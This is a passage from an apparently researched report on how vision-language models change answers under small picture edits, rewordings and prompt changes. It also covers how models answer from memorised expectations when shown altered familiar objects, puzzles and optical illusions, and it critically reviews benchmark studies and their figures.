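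To check whether the choice of questions could explain these differences, Feng and colleagues redrew the set of questions at random many times, comparing two marker styles on the same questions each time. Most styles made a statistically significant difference for at least one model. But with nine models, at least one would pass a 95% test by chance about 37% of the time if the tests were independent, so the size of the largest swings is more convincing than the number of significant results. The check also doesn't cover chance variation in a model's answers to an identical picture, and Feng and colleagues report no repeated runs that would measure it.

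Even the way software saves a picture can affect a model's ranking. JPEG files discard some detail to save space, though people can hardly see the loss at quality settings of 70 and above. Changing the setting between 70 and 90 shifted the rankings considerably on BLINK's depth questions, but made only two models trade places on MME, a benchmark that relies more on general knowledge.

Charts allow a stricter test, because a program can draw the same data in many styles and calculate the right answer. In *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) drew 1,050 charts in eight styles each and gave them to three open models from 2024 and early 2025. Between 59% and 73% of the charts got at least one answer that disagreed with the others. About 30% of the questions asked for a number, and the definition of disagreement appears to count 41 and 42 as different answers, which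 would inflate the rate. But even if every numerical question had a disagreement, at least 42% of the others must have had one too.

The biggest cause was the plotting library, the software that draws the chart. Its effect was more than twice that of the next factor and about ten times the noise floor, so chance can't explain it. *ComplexityWorld* (2026) presented each of 60 puzzles in three forms, with different icons, layouts and wording but the same underlying problem. The models solved far fewer puzzles consistently across all three forms than they solved in their best single form.

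### The same question in other words

The simplest test of wording comes from *Vision language models are unreliable at trivial spatial cognition* (Khemlani, Tran and colleagues, 2025), which uses generated pictures of two objects side by side on a table, such as a blender and a cupcake. Its dataset, TableTest, has 4,032 of these pictures, covering every ordered pair of 64 objects. The paper tested InstructBLIP, Idefics2 and Llama 3.2, three small open models that are now old. Each could name the object in at least 96% of single-object pictures.

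Suppose the blender is on the left. One version of the question asks whether the blender is "to the left of, or to the right of" the cupcake, and another swaps the two phrases. Across all pictures and models, the first version got 89% right answers and the second 66%. Khemlani and colleagues also asked about the object on the right:

| Object asked about | "Left" named first | "Right" named first |
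|---|---|---|
| The one on the left | 89% | 66% |
| The one on the right | 70% | 88% |

The models did better when the true relation was listed first, possibly because of a bias towards the first option, though neither phrase order is harder in itself. To test for this bias, Khemlani and colleagues added an irrelevant relation, "inside of", at the start or end of the list. They rejected the explanation because accuracy was higher with "inside of" first (74%) than last (71%). But the breakdown by question in the same paper gives the opposite result, 71% first and 74% last, so it is still unclear whether the bias exists.

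The averages combine very different results from the three models. Llama 3.2 got 98% on the left-or-right questions and was steady across all four versions, so the instability came from the other two. InstructBLIP scored 51%, which is chance level. In another task, it had to fill in the missing word in sentences such as "The blender is to the ___ of the cupcake". It was right 92% of the time when the answer was "left" and 12% when it was "right", so it must have answered "left" almost regardless of the picture.

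Khemlani and colleagues also replaced each picture with a written description. Idefics2 then answered every left-or-right question correctly, in each version, compared with 85% when it was given the pictures. Confusing wording is therefore unlikely to explain its errors.

Rewording an ordinary question about a picture affects models' answers about as much as editing the picture does. Rosenfeld and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B ten rewordings of each NaturalBench question, and at least one of them changed the answer on 33% of the questions. Translating the questions into eleven languages changed the answer on 39%. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) reports a smaller effect from asking an object's colour in eight different ways. Three older open models gave the same answer to all eight in 82% of cases on average.

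A model that answers a question correctly can also get it wrong when the format of the question changes. *Tinted Frames* (2026) took open-ended questions that a model had answered correctly and asked them again as yes/no or multiple-choice questions. On GQA, a benchmark of questions about photographs, three open models each lost more than 15% of their right answers. Some loss would be expected even if format had no effect. The test starts only from correct answers, including lucky guesses, so random variation can only lower the score.

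### Instructions around the question

A milder change alters only the instructions that come with the question. Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan (2025), in *Promptception*, wrote 61 such prompts and tried them on ten models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their three benchmarks cover single pictures, exam questions with pictures, and videos. Accuracy changed by up to 15% for certain prompts and models.

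Most of the effects were much smaller. Ismithdeen and colleagues sorted the prompts into 15 categories and measured how much each model's accuracy varied within each one. The median standard deviation was 0.78 points.

Some prompts were also deliberately misleading. One included the claim that the answer to 70% of similar questions was C. Another included an instruction to act as a careless student who overlooks details, which cut the accuracy of the two commercial models by about half. A model that follows this instruction is doing what the user asked, so the drop isn't evidence of brittleness.

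The harmless prompts are more informative. On the exam questions, GPT-4o scored 53.5% with the simplest prompt, a direct request for the option letter, and averaged 57.8% across the prompts, excluding the extremes. The commercial models generally did better when a prompt let them reason, which may explain the gap. Misspellings and poor grammar lowered the accuracy of the open models but not of the commercial ones.

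### Did the meaning really stay the same?

Rewording a question can shift its meaning slightly, so a different answer may be reasonable. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, the open model InternVL-26B scored between 55% and 57% on two wordings and above 76% on the others. One of the two was "Can you tell me the color of the car?", which is literally a yes/no question. The other asked the model to "describe" the colour, which invites a sentence instead of one word. The model may have recognised the colour equally well each time and only begun its reply differently.

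The main studies vary in how well they guard against this, and in whether they repeated identical inputs:

| Study | What keeps the right answer the same | Identical inputs repeated? |
|---|---|---|
| Rosenfeld and colleagues | Small edits to pictures; an AI model told to keep the meaning of questions | No |
| Feng and colleagues | The marked points stay where they are | None reported |
| Khemlani and colleagues | Logic: the wordings are equivalent | None reported |
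| Ismithdeen and colleagues | Question, options and picture untouched, but some prompts mislead | Three runs, open models, one benchmark |
| Khanbayov and Kurban | The same data behind every chart | Yes, eight answers per fixed picture |

Rosenfeld and colleagues generated the rewordings with Qwen3-8B, a small language model, and report no human check of whether the meaning stayed the same. Some of the 33% may therefore come from bad paraphrases. The shifts and crops don't have this problem, except for the occasional crop that removes something relevant.

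None of the first four studies reports testing people on the altered versions. Khemlani and colleagues assumed that people would score close to 100% on TableTest. That assumption seems safe for a picture of a blender beside a cupcake, but less safe for the depth questions, where a larger marker might make it harder to tell which point the question refers to.

The lack of repeated runs matters more for some models than for others. With random sampling turned off, an open model on a researcher's own computer will mostly give the same answer to the same input, so chance can explain only a little of its instability. Chance may explain more of the changes in hosted models such as GPT-4o and Gemini. In *Promptception*, the repeated runs differed by less than 0.3 points of accuracy, but total accuracy can stay level while some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

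Rosenfeld and colleagues checked whether the model's answer about their picture of monarch butterflies changed because the model was nearly undecided. Its probability for "yes" moved a long way as the picture shifted, rather than staying near one half, so in this example at least, the model was confident in both of its contradictory answers.

### Are stable answers more often right?

Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 79% of the NaturalBench questions correctly. It was right on 85% of the questions where rewording never changed its answer. For 43% of the questions, its answer stayed the same under every kind of change, including translation, and it got 91% of those right.

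The stability of small models' answers helps predict whether a larger model is right. For each question, Rosenfeld and colleagues recorded which kinds of change left the small open models' answers intact. They then trained a simple classifier to use this record to predict whether Gemini 2.0 Flash had answered correctly, and tested it on questions held back from training. When the classifier was set so that 92% of the answers it marked as correct were correct, it identified 40% of Gemini's correct answers. Gemini's own confidence identified only 21% at the same level of reliability.

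Gemini was already right on 82% of the questions, so the gain is about ten points on a minority of them. It still suggests that different models tend to be unstable on some of the same questions. The overlap is modest, since the correlation in stability between pairs of open models ranged from 0.11 to 0.35 when the picture was edited.

A model can give consistent answers to reworded questions while ignoring the picture, so consistency alone is a poor guide to its quality. *Consistent but Dangerous* (2026) tested five medical model configurations on questions about chest X-rays. Those that changed their answers least under rewording also most often gave the same answers when researchers removed the X-ray.

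### Models of 2026

The best evidence on recent leading models comes from *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (Jung, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), which slightly brightened or darkened pictures from M3CoT, a benchmark of multi-step reasoning problems. The changes were like shifting a camera's exposure by 0.45 to 0.65 stops. One stop doubles the light, so the brighter versions had about 1.4 to 1.6 times as much light as the originals. A person might notice the difference side by side, but it would rarely hide anything in the picture.

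| Model | Accuracy on original pictures | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 9.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.8% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.3% | 47.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 47.8% | 62.4% |

The two commercial models are far steadier than the two open ones, which are also much smaller and less accurate. Differences in accuracy don't fully explain this. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 score within two points of each other on the original pictures, yet Claude's flip rate is more than twice GPT-5.5's.

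These rates probably show how often at least one of many attempts per picture changed the answer. When Jung and colleagues searched for edits that changed an answer, they stopped after 15 failed tries. Across three kinds of edit to M3CoT pictures, 49% of searches succeeded for Qwen and 63% for Gemma, close to the flip rates in the table. If they counted flips for the commercial models in the same way, a single change in brightness would alter far fewer than 9.6% of GPT-5.5's answers.

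Some of the flips in the table would probably have happened with no change in brightness. Jung and colleagues turned off random sampling "where available" and do not report testing the same picture more than once. In the rough check by Paruchuri and colleagues, ChatGPT 5.5 and, less often, Claude Opus 4.7 gave different answers to identical input. This randomness also makes the comparison between Claude and GPT uncertain.

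The evidence on rewording is more specialised. *PSF-Med* (2026) reports flip rates of 19.3% for GPT-5-mini and 22.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on medical images. These rates come from the 500 questions on which models had changed their answers most often, so the rates on ordinary questions should be lower. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026), rewording questions about microscope slides changed 8% to 23% of the answers of four systems. Their accuracy did not detectably change, because about as many answers became right as became wrong.

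None of these studies ran the same edits on GPT-4o and its successors, so they can't show how much OpenAI's models have improved. None includes a model as recent as GPT-6, either. The closest available evidence is GPT-6.2 Astra's high all-versions accuracy in the test by Kelly and colleagues, but that score includes text-only puzzles, so it doesn't isolate the effect of redrawing a picture.

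## Do models notice when a familiar object or problem has been altered?

In early 2025, the leading models almost never detected such changes. When shown a dog with five legs, for example, they nearly always answered that it had four. Some 2026 models do far better on the same pictures, but others still often give the usual number.

An extra leg is an answer-altering change, so here, unlike with a shuffle or a rewording, a model fails by keeping its answer.

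### How to add a leg to a dog

The main evidence comes from VLMBias, a benchmark that Vo, Nguyen and colleagues built in *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (2026) from pictures of familiar things. They changed one countable detail in each picture and asked models for the count. VLMBias has 464 different pictures, each saved at three sizes, for a total of 1,392 images.

Vo and colleagues used OpenAI's o4-mini to list well-known animal species, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to draw each one from the side and then add a leg. Such edits often go wrong, so they ran each edit four times, checked the results and kept one picture per animal in which the extra leg was clear. That left 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. Gemini also often drew the normal four rings when asked for an Audi with five, so they drew the altered car logos separately and edited them onto the cars by hand. They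 generated the flags, chess positions, game boards, illusions and grids with code, so those changes are exact.

Each picture came with three questions. For an animal, these were "How many legs does this animal have?", "Count the legs of this animal" and "Is this an animal with 4 legs?". The questions avoided names, so they described a Nike swoosh as a "stylized curve". Earlier tests had often put a misleading claim in the question, which made it hard to tell whether the wording or the picture had misled the model.

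Vo and colleagues tested five models from the first half of 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. They first checked that the models knew the originals, using 132 questions about 66 unmodified pictures. All five models got every question right.

### Results by subject

The table gives averages over the five models. The last column is the share of answers that matched the mistake Vo and colleagues had predicted, such as three stripes for an altered Adidas logo.

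| Subject | Different pictures | Change | Right | Expected mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 91 | one extra leg | 2% | 94% |
| Logos | 69 | altered element, such as a fourth Adidas stripe | 6% | 93% |
| Flags | 40 | one star or stripe more or fewer | 9% | 89% |
| Chess pieces | 48 | one piece removed or replaced | 26% | 68% |
| Game boards | 28 | one row or column more or fewer | 2% | 93% |
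| Optical illusions | 132 | half unaltered, half with the answer reversed | 51% | 49% |
| Patterned grids | 56 | one cell breaks the pattern | 22% | 43% |
| Average of the seven | | | 17.05% | 75.70% |

The two averages combine different kinds of tests. The illusion questions are yes/no, so a model that guesses gets half of them right. Vo and colleagues invented the grid patterns, so no model could have memorized them, and the expected mistake is the number that would fit the surrounding cells. On the five familiar subjects alone, the models were right 9% of the time and gave the usual value 87% of the time.

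Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the normal number of legs for every altered animal. GPT-4.1 did best, with 11% accuracy on mammals and 5% on birds.

On logos, the models got 18% right for shoes and less than 1% for cars, where the logo takes up much less of the picture. Stars on flags (12%) were easier than stripes (5%), perhaps because stripes touch one another. On Western chess positions, o3 and o4-mini were right more than half the time, while the two models without extended reasoning got 8% and 12%. No model got any Sudoku or Go boards right.

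The yes/no question gave a similar result, with 100% accuracy on the originals and 25% on the altered pictures. This is weaker evidence than the counts, because "yes" is correct for every original and wrong for every altered picture. A model that tends to agree would produce the same pattern without remembering anything.

These errors are mostly systematic. Vo and colleagues ran o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet five times on every question, and on average the models gave their most common answer 93% of the time. At least one of the five answers was right on only 27% of the questions. The models' average stated confidence was 91%.

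### Names, backgrounds and second thoughts

Vo and colleagues then tried to make the usual answer more or less tempting.

| What they did | Models | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the subject's name above the picture | 5 | 17.1% | 12.6% |
| Put the subject's name in the question | 2 | 18.4% | 13.7% |
| Removed the background | 5 | 17.1% | 38.1% |
| Told the model to rely only on what is visible | 5 | 17.1% | 18.9% |
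| Asked it to double-check its answer | 5 | 17.1% | 19.8% |
| Told it to locate each leg and then count (animals only) | 5 | 2.1% | 2.8% |

Naming the subject in the question lowered accuracy, even though counting from the picture was no harder. Most of the drop came from chess, where o4-mini fell from 44% to 16%. Names made no difference on animals, but accuracy there was already close to zero.

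Removing the background had by far the largest effect, and the share of usual answers also fell from 76% to 35%. "Background" is a loose term here. For animals, Vo and colleagues cropped the picture to the legs, which removed most of the animal as well as the scenery. For flags and boards, they redrew the picture so that it looked quite different from the original. These edits make the subject harder to recognise, but they also leave less clutter to search through, so some of the gain may come from easier counting.

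Asking the models to double-check raised their scores by less than three points. Apparently, they either re-examined the image and still counted four legs, or did not re-examine it.

For o3, o4-mini and xAI's Grok-4, accuracy rose with the number of reasoning tokens to a peak of about 40% and then fell. The usual answer became steadily rarer, so beyond the peak the models were replacing it with other wrong answers. This decline doesn't prove that longer reasoning lowers accuracy, because the models set their own reasoning length and pictures that are hard to count may lead to longer reasoning. o3 used no reasoning tokens on 36% of questions.

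The same problem affects the results for tools. In ChatGPT, o4-mini could crop and enlarge pictures with code. When it did so, it answered about 52% of questions correctly. But it used tools on only 30% of questions, and its overall accuracy was 25%, compared with 23% without tools.

### Recall or poor counting?

Vo and colleagues attribute the failures to what this report calls recall, in which a model answers from what it learned in training about a familiar picture instead of from the picture shown. The evidence for this is that the models knew the originals, people could see the changes, and most of the wrong answers were exactly the value that fits the original.

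The perfect score on the originals shows that the models had learned that a dog has four legs. But a model could get that score without counting anything, so the score doesn't rule out that the models are simply bad at counting.

The evidence that people can see the change covers only animals. Vo and colleagues showed pictures to 78 volunteers for between 0.2 and 2 seconds. The volunteers got 94% of the altered animals right with two seconds, but only 50% with 0.2 seconds. They also gave the normal number of legs much more often at the shorter time, so people make this mistake too when they see a picture only briefly. The volunteers chose from a list of answers, whereas the models had to produce a number, but that can't account for the gap between the volunteers' 94% and the models' 2%. Nobody tested people on the Go boards, where telling 19 lines from 20 would take careful counting.

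The pattern of errors is stronger evidence that the models weren't simply miscounting. A model that miscounts legs should sometimes answer three or six for a five-legged dog, but these models nearly always answered four. They also did better on some pictures with much more to count. For example, o3 was right 57% of the time on altered Western chess positions, compared with 1% on altered animals.

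In an early trial by Vo and colleagues, some models, including o4-mini, correctly counted four stripes on an altered Adidas logo shown on a plain white background. The researchers then put the logos on athletes' shoes to make the task harder. The models could evidently count to four, but something about the familiar setting interfered. The logo pictures also aren't a neutral sample, because the researchers chose the setting after some models had succeeded on an easier version.

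Accuracy rose only from 15% on the smallest pictures to 18% on the largest, which are three times as wide and tall. Moondream, a tiny model trained to point at objects, got 74% of the altered animals right, so a model can detect the extra legs.

Other results partly support the rival account. When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds, the share of usual answers fell by 41 percentage points, but accuracy rose by only 21. About 27% of the answers were then wrong in some other way, up from 7%. If recall had been the only problem, most of the usual answers that disappeared should have been replaced by correct ones.

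Vo and colleagues showed o4-mini one normal and one five-legged animal, both with verified labels, and told it that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. The share of answers giving the usual number fell from 97% to 13%, but accuracy reached only 8%. The remaining 79% of answers were wrong in some other way. With the same help, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 10% to 61%, but a model given this hint and a five-legged example could guess "five" without counting.

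The most direct control used rectangles, which have no usual number. Vo and colleagues tested LLaVA-OneVision-S, a very small open model, on pictures of four or five rectangles and pictures of mammals with four or five legs. It scored 66% on the rectangles and 50% on the mammals, no better than guessing. It answered "four" for 99% of the five-legged mammals. Familiarity clearly made the results worse, but the model also counted poorly in general, getting about a third of the rectangle pictures wrong. A simple classifier trained on the output of the model's visual encoder could tell four legs from five 95% of the time, although it may have relied partly on traces of the image editing.

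Vo and colleagues also showed models an original image of an animal beside its altered version and asked whether the two animals had the same number of legs. The models correctly answered no only 12% of the time. They may have recalled the usual number of legs instead of counting, but they may also tend to say yes, and the test had no pairs for which "yes" was correct.

Recall best explains why the models chose the usual number. Weak counting helps explain why they often failed to find the right number even when something stopped them from using the usual one. In the grids, more than half of the wrong answers followed the pattern of the surrounding cells, so models can evidently also form an expectation from the picture alone.

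### Elementary problems with one condition changed

Models make the same kind of mistake with familiar problems. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, collected classic puzzles from Chinese websites, mostly brain teasers and reasoning problems for children, and changed a few words in each so that it needed a different solution. Their benchmark, RoR-Bench, has 57 matched pairs with images and 158 in text only. Seventeen people wrote the pairs, and six moderators checked them for errors and ambiguity.

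One of the image pairs shows a stack of identical diamonds, each shaded from dark at the top to light at the bottom. In a well-known illusion, the lower rows look darker than the upper ones. The original question is whether the diamonds *overall* appear to get darker from top to bottom, and the answer is yes. The altered question is whether *each* diamond does, and the answer is no, because each one gets lighter.

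Both versions use the same picture, so the model has to notice one changed phrase and look at a single diamond. A model that repeats the usual explanation of the famous effect will get the original version right and the altered version wrong. OpenAI's o1 got the altered version wrong, but the question ends with "right?", so a model that tends to agree would make the same mistake.

Yan and colleagues gave the image pairs to 15 models from 2024 and early 2025, with five tries per problem. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was right.

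| Model | Original image problems | Altered image problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 91% | 18% |
| o1 | 90% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 71% | 33% |
| Nova Pro | 60% | 52% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52% | 41% |
| Average | 68% | 33% |

The three models that did best on the originals did worst on the altered versions. We would expect this if those models knew the classic puzzles best and relied on that knowledge. With 57 problems, small differences between models could be due to chance, but a fall from 91% to 18% is far too large for that.

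On the text problems, the average score across 23 models fell further, from 73% to 21%. In one, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, and the question is when they will meet. In the altered version they drive away from each other, so they never meet. Here the models that did better on the originals also tended to do better on the altered problems (a correlation of about 0.72), though the best of them, o1, still scored only 30%. These results suggest that the habit isn't limited to pictures, though they aren't evidence about vision itself.

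Part of the drop comes from how Yan and colleagues chose the problems. They kept only originals that leading models could already solve but did not filter the altered versions this way, so scores were likely to fall somewhat even if the models were not recalling solutions. The main scores also record only whether an answer was right, so they do not show how many wrong answers repeated the original solution. VLMBias is persuasive because it includes that evidence.

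A model might also treat the altered phrase as a typing error and answer the original question. To test this, Yan and colleagues added a note saying that the problem was correct and that the model should follow it literally. Average accuracy on the altered image problems rose only from 33% to 37%. GPT-4.5's accuracy rose from 18% to 41%, so treating changes as typing errors may explain a good part of that model's failures. But the note also lowered GPT-4.5's accuracy on the original problems from 91% to 77%.

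There seem to be no published RoR-Bench results for later models, so these figures describe early 2025 only.

### Later models on altered pictures

VLMBias remains difficult for newer models. Vo and colleagues later tested GPT-5, which scored 31%, and Grok-4, which scored 18%. GPT-5 answered 85% of the chess questions correctly but only 5% of the animal questions.

ByteDance Seed, the AI group of the Chinese company ByteDance, later ran the benchmark on newer models to compare them with its own. It reported the February 2026 scores in *Seed2.0*, a set of results for its new model family, and published an updated set in late April.

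| Model | VLMBias score | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21% | February 2026 |
| GPT-5.2 | 28% | February 2026 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 51% | February 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | April 2026 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | April 2026 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | April 2026 |
| Seed2.0 Lite | 81% | April 2026 |

The best scores have risen from 20% to about 80% in a year, so the 17% average no longer describes the strongest models. But two leading models of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, did little better than models from early 2025.

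In the same February results, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 91% on CountBench, a benchmark of ordinary counting. CountBench and VLMBias use different pictures, so the comparison is rough, but general weakness at counting can't easily explain a fall from 90% on CountBench to 21% on VLMBias.

ByteDance has an interest in the comparison and does not break down the scores by subject, so a high score could hide continued failure on animals, as GPT-5's average partly did. VLMBias has been public since 2025, so developers may have trained on it or on similar pictures. There seem to be no published VLMBias scores for GPT-6, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

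Some of these models do worse on new pictures. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports that GPT-5 answered 93% of counting questions correctly on original pictures but only 15% on altered ones. On the altered pictures, 85% of its answers gave the usual count. Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model, did about the same. The effect depends heavily on the kind of picture, though. On industrial pictures, GPT-5 did better on the altered versions (85%) than on the originals (73%).

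The most careful follow-up is *CounterCount*, in which Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 matched pairs of images from 379 subjects, such as a rabbit with two ears and one with four. They kept most of the counts small because models count small numbers fairly well, which makes it more likely that an error comes from recalling the usual number rather than from miscounting. They tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, with reasoning switched off.

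With four options to choose from, the models got an average of 92% of the original pictures right and 50% of the altered ones. They gave the usual count in 77% of their errors. When they had to write the number instead, about 74% of errors were still the usual count, so the choice of options doesn't explain the pattern. People got 99% of the original pictures and 98% of the altered ones right, but each answer was a majority vote among 25 people, which is more reliable than one person's answer.

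Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score on the original pictures, 97%, but got only 48% of the altered ones right. Two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8 27B, got 65% and 62% of the altered pictures right, so ranking the three models by their scores on the originals would have put them in the wrong order for this task.

Vo and colleagues found that the larger versions of two open model families, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral, gave the usual answer more often than the smaller ones, which suggested that models with more knowledge rely more on recall. Alzahrani and colleagues, however, found that larger models got more altered pictures right in most families, the exception being Gemma 3.

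Naming the animal made almost no difference in CounterCount either, so the picture alone seems enough to trigger the usual answer. When Alzahrani and colleagues blurred everything except the parts to count, accuracy rose by 4.3 points. Warning the models that some pictures had unusual counts raised accuracy by the same amount, to 54%. Switching on reasoning for four of the open models added 3.8 points.

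Models in CounterCount missed removed parts much more often than added ones. They gave the usual count for about two thirds of the pictures with something removed, such as a three-legged animal, but for only 22% to 36% of those with something added. The animals in VLMBias all have an extra leg, so they don't test whether models notice a missing one.

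## What happens when a famous optical illusion is altered?

Vision-language models often give the textbook answer to a famous illusion even when a change to the picture has made that answer wrong. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 was right on 92% of unaltered illusions and 4% of altered ones. Recall of the textbook answer explains much of that gap, but not all of it.

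The Ebbinghaus figure shows how the test works. Two equal circles sit side by side, one surrounded by small circles and the other by large ones. To most people, the one among the small circles looks larger. A model asked whether the two are the same size can correctly answer yes either by comparing them in the picture or by recognising the figure and recalling that its circles are equal.

When asked whether the two circles in the unaltered picture are the same size, a model that compares them and a model that recalls the illusion both answer "yes", so that picture can't be used to distinguish the models. If one circle is made larger and the rings stay the same, the model that compares the circles switches to "no", while the model that relies on recall still answers "yes". Testing only the unaltered picture can even make a model that relies on recall look better than people, since it gives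 the correct answer where they see a difference. Vo and colleagues found an average accuracy of 51% on the illusions in VLMBias, which is about what a model would get by treating every picture as unaltered.

### The first altered illusions

In *The Illusion-Illusion*, Ullman (2024) altered ten well-known illusions so that nothing deceptive was left. For example, the arrowheads in the Müller-Lyer illusion make two equal lines look unequal, but Ullman drew lines of plainly different lengths. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini mistook most of the altered pictures for illusions, and nearly all of them when the question began "In the following visual illusion". Ullman used one altered picture per illusion and was the only person to score the answers, so the test shows that the failure exists but not how common it is.

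*Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features* (Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues, 2025) compared models with 52 volunteers, asking which circle in each picture *is* bigger and which *appears* bigger. On unaltered illusions, GPT-4o got both questions right 75% of the time, compared with 62.5% for the volunteers' most common answers. The researchers then tested each model on altered versions of the illusions it had passed. GPT-4o got both questions right on 14% of these and Claude 3.5 on none, while the volunteers' most common answers were all correct.

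A further check removed the misleading parts, leaving only two unequal shapes. GPT-4o's score rose to 52%, but Claude's rose only to 12%. Claude was evidently failing to report a plain difference even without an illusion. So although the results look like recall, a tendency to answer "same" would explain Claude's score equally well.

### How VI-Probe varies pictures and questions

VI-Probe, the benchmark that Sun and colleagues published in January 2026, applies this check to 27 illusions of size, colour and orientation. A program draws each picture in several versions. These are the main ones for the Ebbinghaus figure:

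| Version | Rings | Inner circles | Same size? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | present | equal | yes |
| Altered | present | unequal | no |
| Original control | removed | equal | yes |
| Altered control | removed | unequal | no |

The altered versions come in ten strengths. If a model misses the difference between two bare circles, its failure with the rings present is little evidence of whether it is relying on recall.

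The wording varies separately. Each picture comes with a question and its reverse, such as "Are the two circles the same size?" and "Are the two circles different sizes?". A model that says yes to both is responding to something other than the circles. Write $a^f_i$ and $a^r_i$ for the answers to the two questions about picture $i$, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and $y_i$ for the right answer to the first. Over $N$ pictures,

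$$\text{polarity-flip consistency}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[a^r_i=1-a^f_i\big]$$

$$\text{polarity-flip accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[a^f_i=y_i\text{ and }a^r_i=1-y_i\big]$$

Sun and colleagues define the template fixation index as the share of pairs in which the model gives the same answer twice, which equals one minus the consistency. The index was 47% for the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-3B, so its answers reveal little about what it detected in the images. GPT-5 was consistent on 92% of pairs but right on only 61%. In the other 31% of pairs, its answers were consistent but both wrong, so confusion over the wording can't explain those errors.

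In the VI-Probe scores below, a picture counts as correct only if both answers are right. Random guessing would therefore score 25%. A model that always treats the two circles as equal would score 100% on the originals and 0% on the altered pictures, for an average of 50%.

The last measure, the illusion multiplier, compares the drop in accuracy with and without the misleading parts. With $A$ for accuracy,

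$$R=\frac{|A_{\text{original}}-A_{\text{altered}}|}{|A_{\text{original control}}-A_{\text{altered control}}|+0.001}$$

where the 0.001 only prevents division by zero. For GPT-5, accuracy fell by 87 points on the illusions and 44 on the controls, which gives an $R$ of about 2.

### Results by model and illusion

Sun and colleagues tested 15 models, most of them from 2025. These are the results for six:

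| Model | Original | Altered | Original control | Altered control | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% | 4% | 97% | 52% | 1.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76% | 21% | 92% | 50% | 1.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 68% | 28% | 89% | 49% | 1.01 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 71% | 23% | 89% | 30% | 0.81 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | 51% | 84% | 62% | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22% | 14% | 74% | 11% | 0.13 |

Eleven of the fifteen models averaged between 46% and 49% across original and altered illusions. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both averaged 48%, but GPT-5 got nearly all its right answers on the originals, while Haiku was right about half the time on each kind.

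GPT-5 got only 52% of the altered controls right, so it missed about half the differences even when nothing surrounded them. Some differences were probably too small for people to notice too, since some alterations fall below the minimum strength that Sun and colleagues mark, at which people noticed about 95% of changes. The illusion therefore accounts for the drop from 52% to 4%, but not the whole drop from 92%. The breakdown by strength is hard to interpret because GPT-5's accuracy on the controls reportedly fell from 70% to 25% as the alteration grew stronger, although a larger difference should be easier to see.

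Single illusions give clearer evidence:

| Model | Ebbinghaus, original | Altered | Altered, no rings | Müller-Lyer, original | Altered | Altered, no arrowheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 0% | 83% | 100% | 1% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 0% | 71% | 100% | 1% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 100% | 0% | 80% | 100% | 3% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 96% | 95% | 55% | 61% | 99% |
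| Qwen3-VL-235B | 100% | 0% | 45% | 100% | 99% | 32% |

Claude Opus 4.1 noticed that the circles were unequal in 80% of the pictures without rings and in none of the pictures with them. Since it could usually see the difference and didn't answer "same" to everything, the rings must have caused the errors. The obvious explanation is that the model was recalling the famous figure.

Recall isn't the only possible explanation. The rings also clutter the picture, and a model that can't compare circles in a crowded picture might answer "same" by default. But one of Ullman's results favours recall, because the models did worse when the question merely called the picture an illusion, which added no clutter.

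### Do different models fail for different reasons?

Sun and colleagues attribute GPT-5's failures to memory overriding vision, because its $R$ is far above 1. They interpret Claude Opus 4.1's $R$, which is close to 1, as a sign that memory and vision compete, and the Qwen models' values below 1 as a sign of weak vision.

The label fits GPT-5 well, but $R$ describes the other models poorly. Opus has an $R$ of about 1 over all 27 illusions, yet it behaves like GPT-5 on Ebbinghaus and Müller-Lyer. Its average combines illusions where the misleading parts matter a lot with others where they matter hardly at all. Qwen2.5-VL-3B has a low $R$ partly because it got so few originals right that its accuracy could not fall much.

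Sun and colleagues take Claude Haiku 4.5's low $R$ as a sign that it relies on what it sees, but this is also doubtful. On the Ebbinghaus figure, it got every original wrong and 96% of the altered versions right, which is roughly what a model would score by always answering that the circles differ. It may have seen the illusion as people do, or it may just tend to answer "different". That tendency probably played some part, because the model also got a third of the equal circles wrong when they were shown alone.

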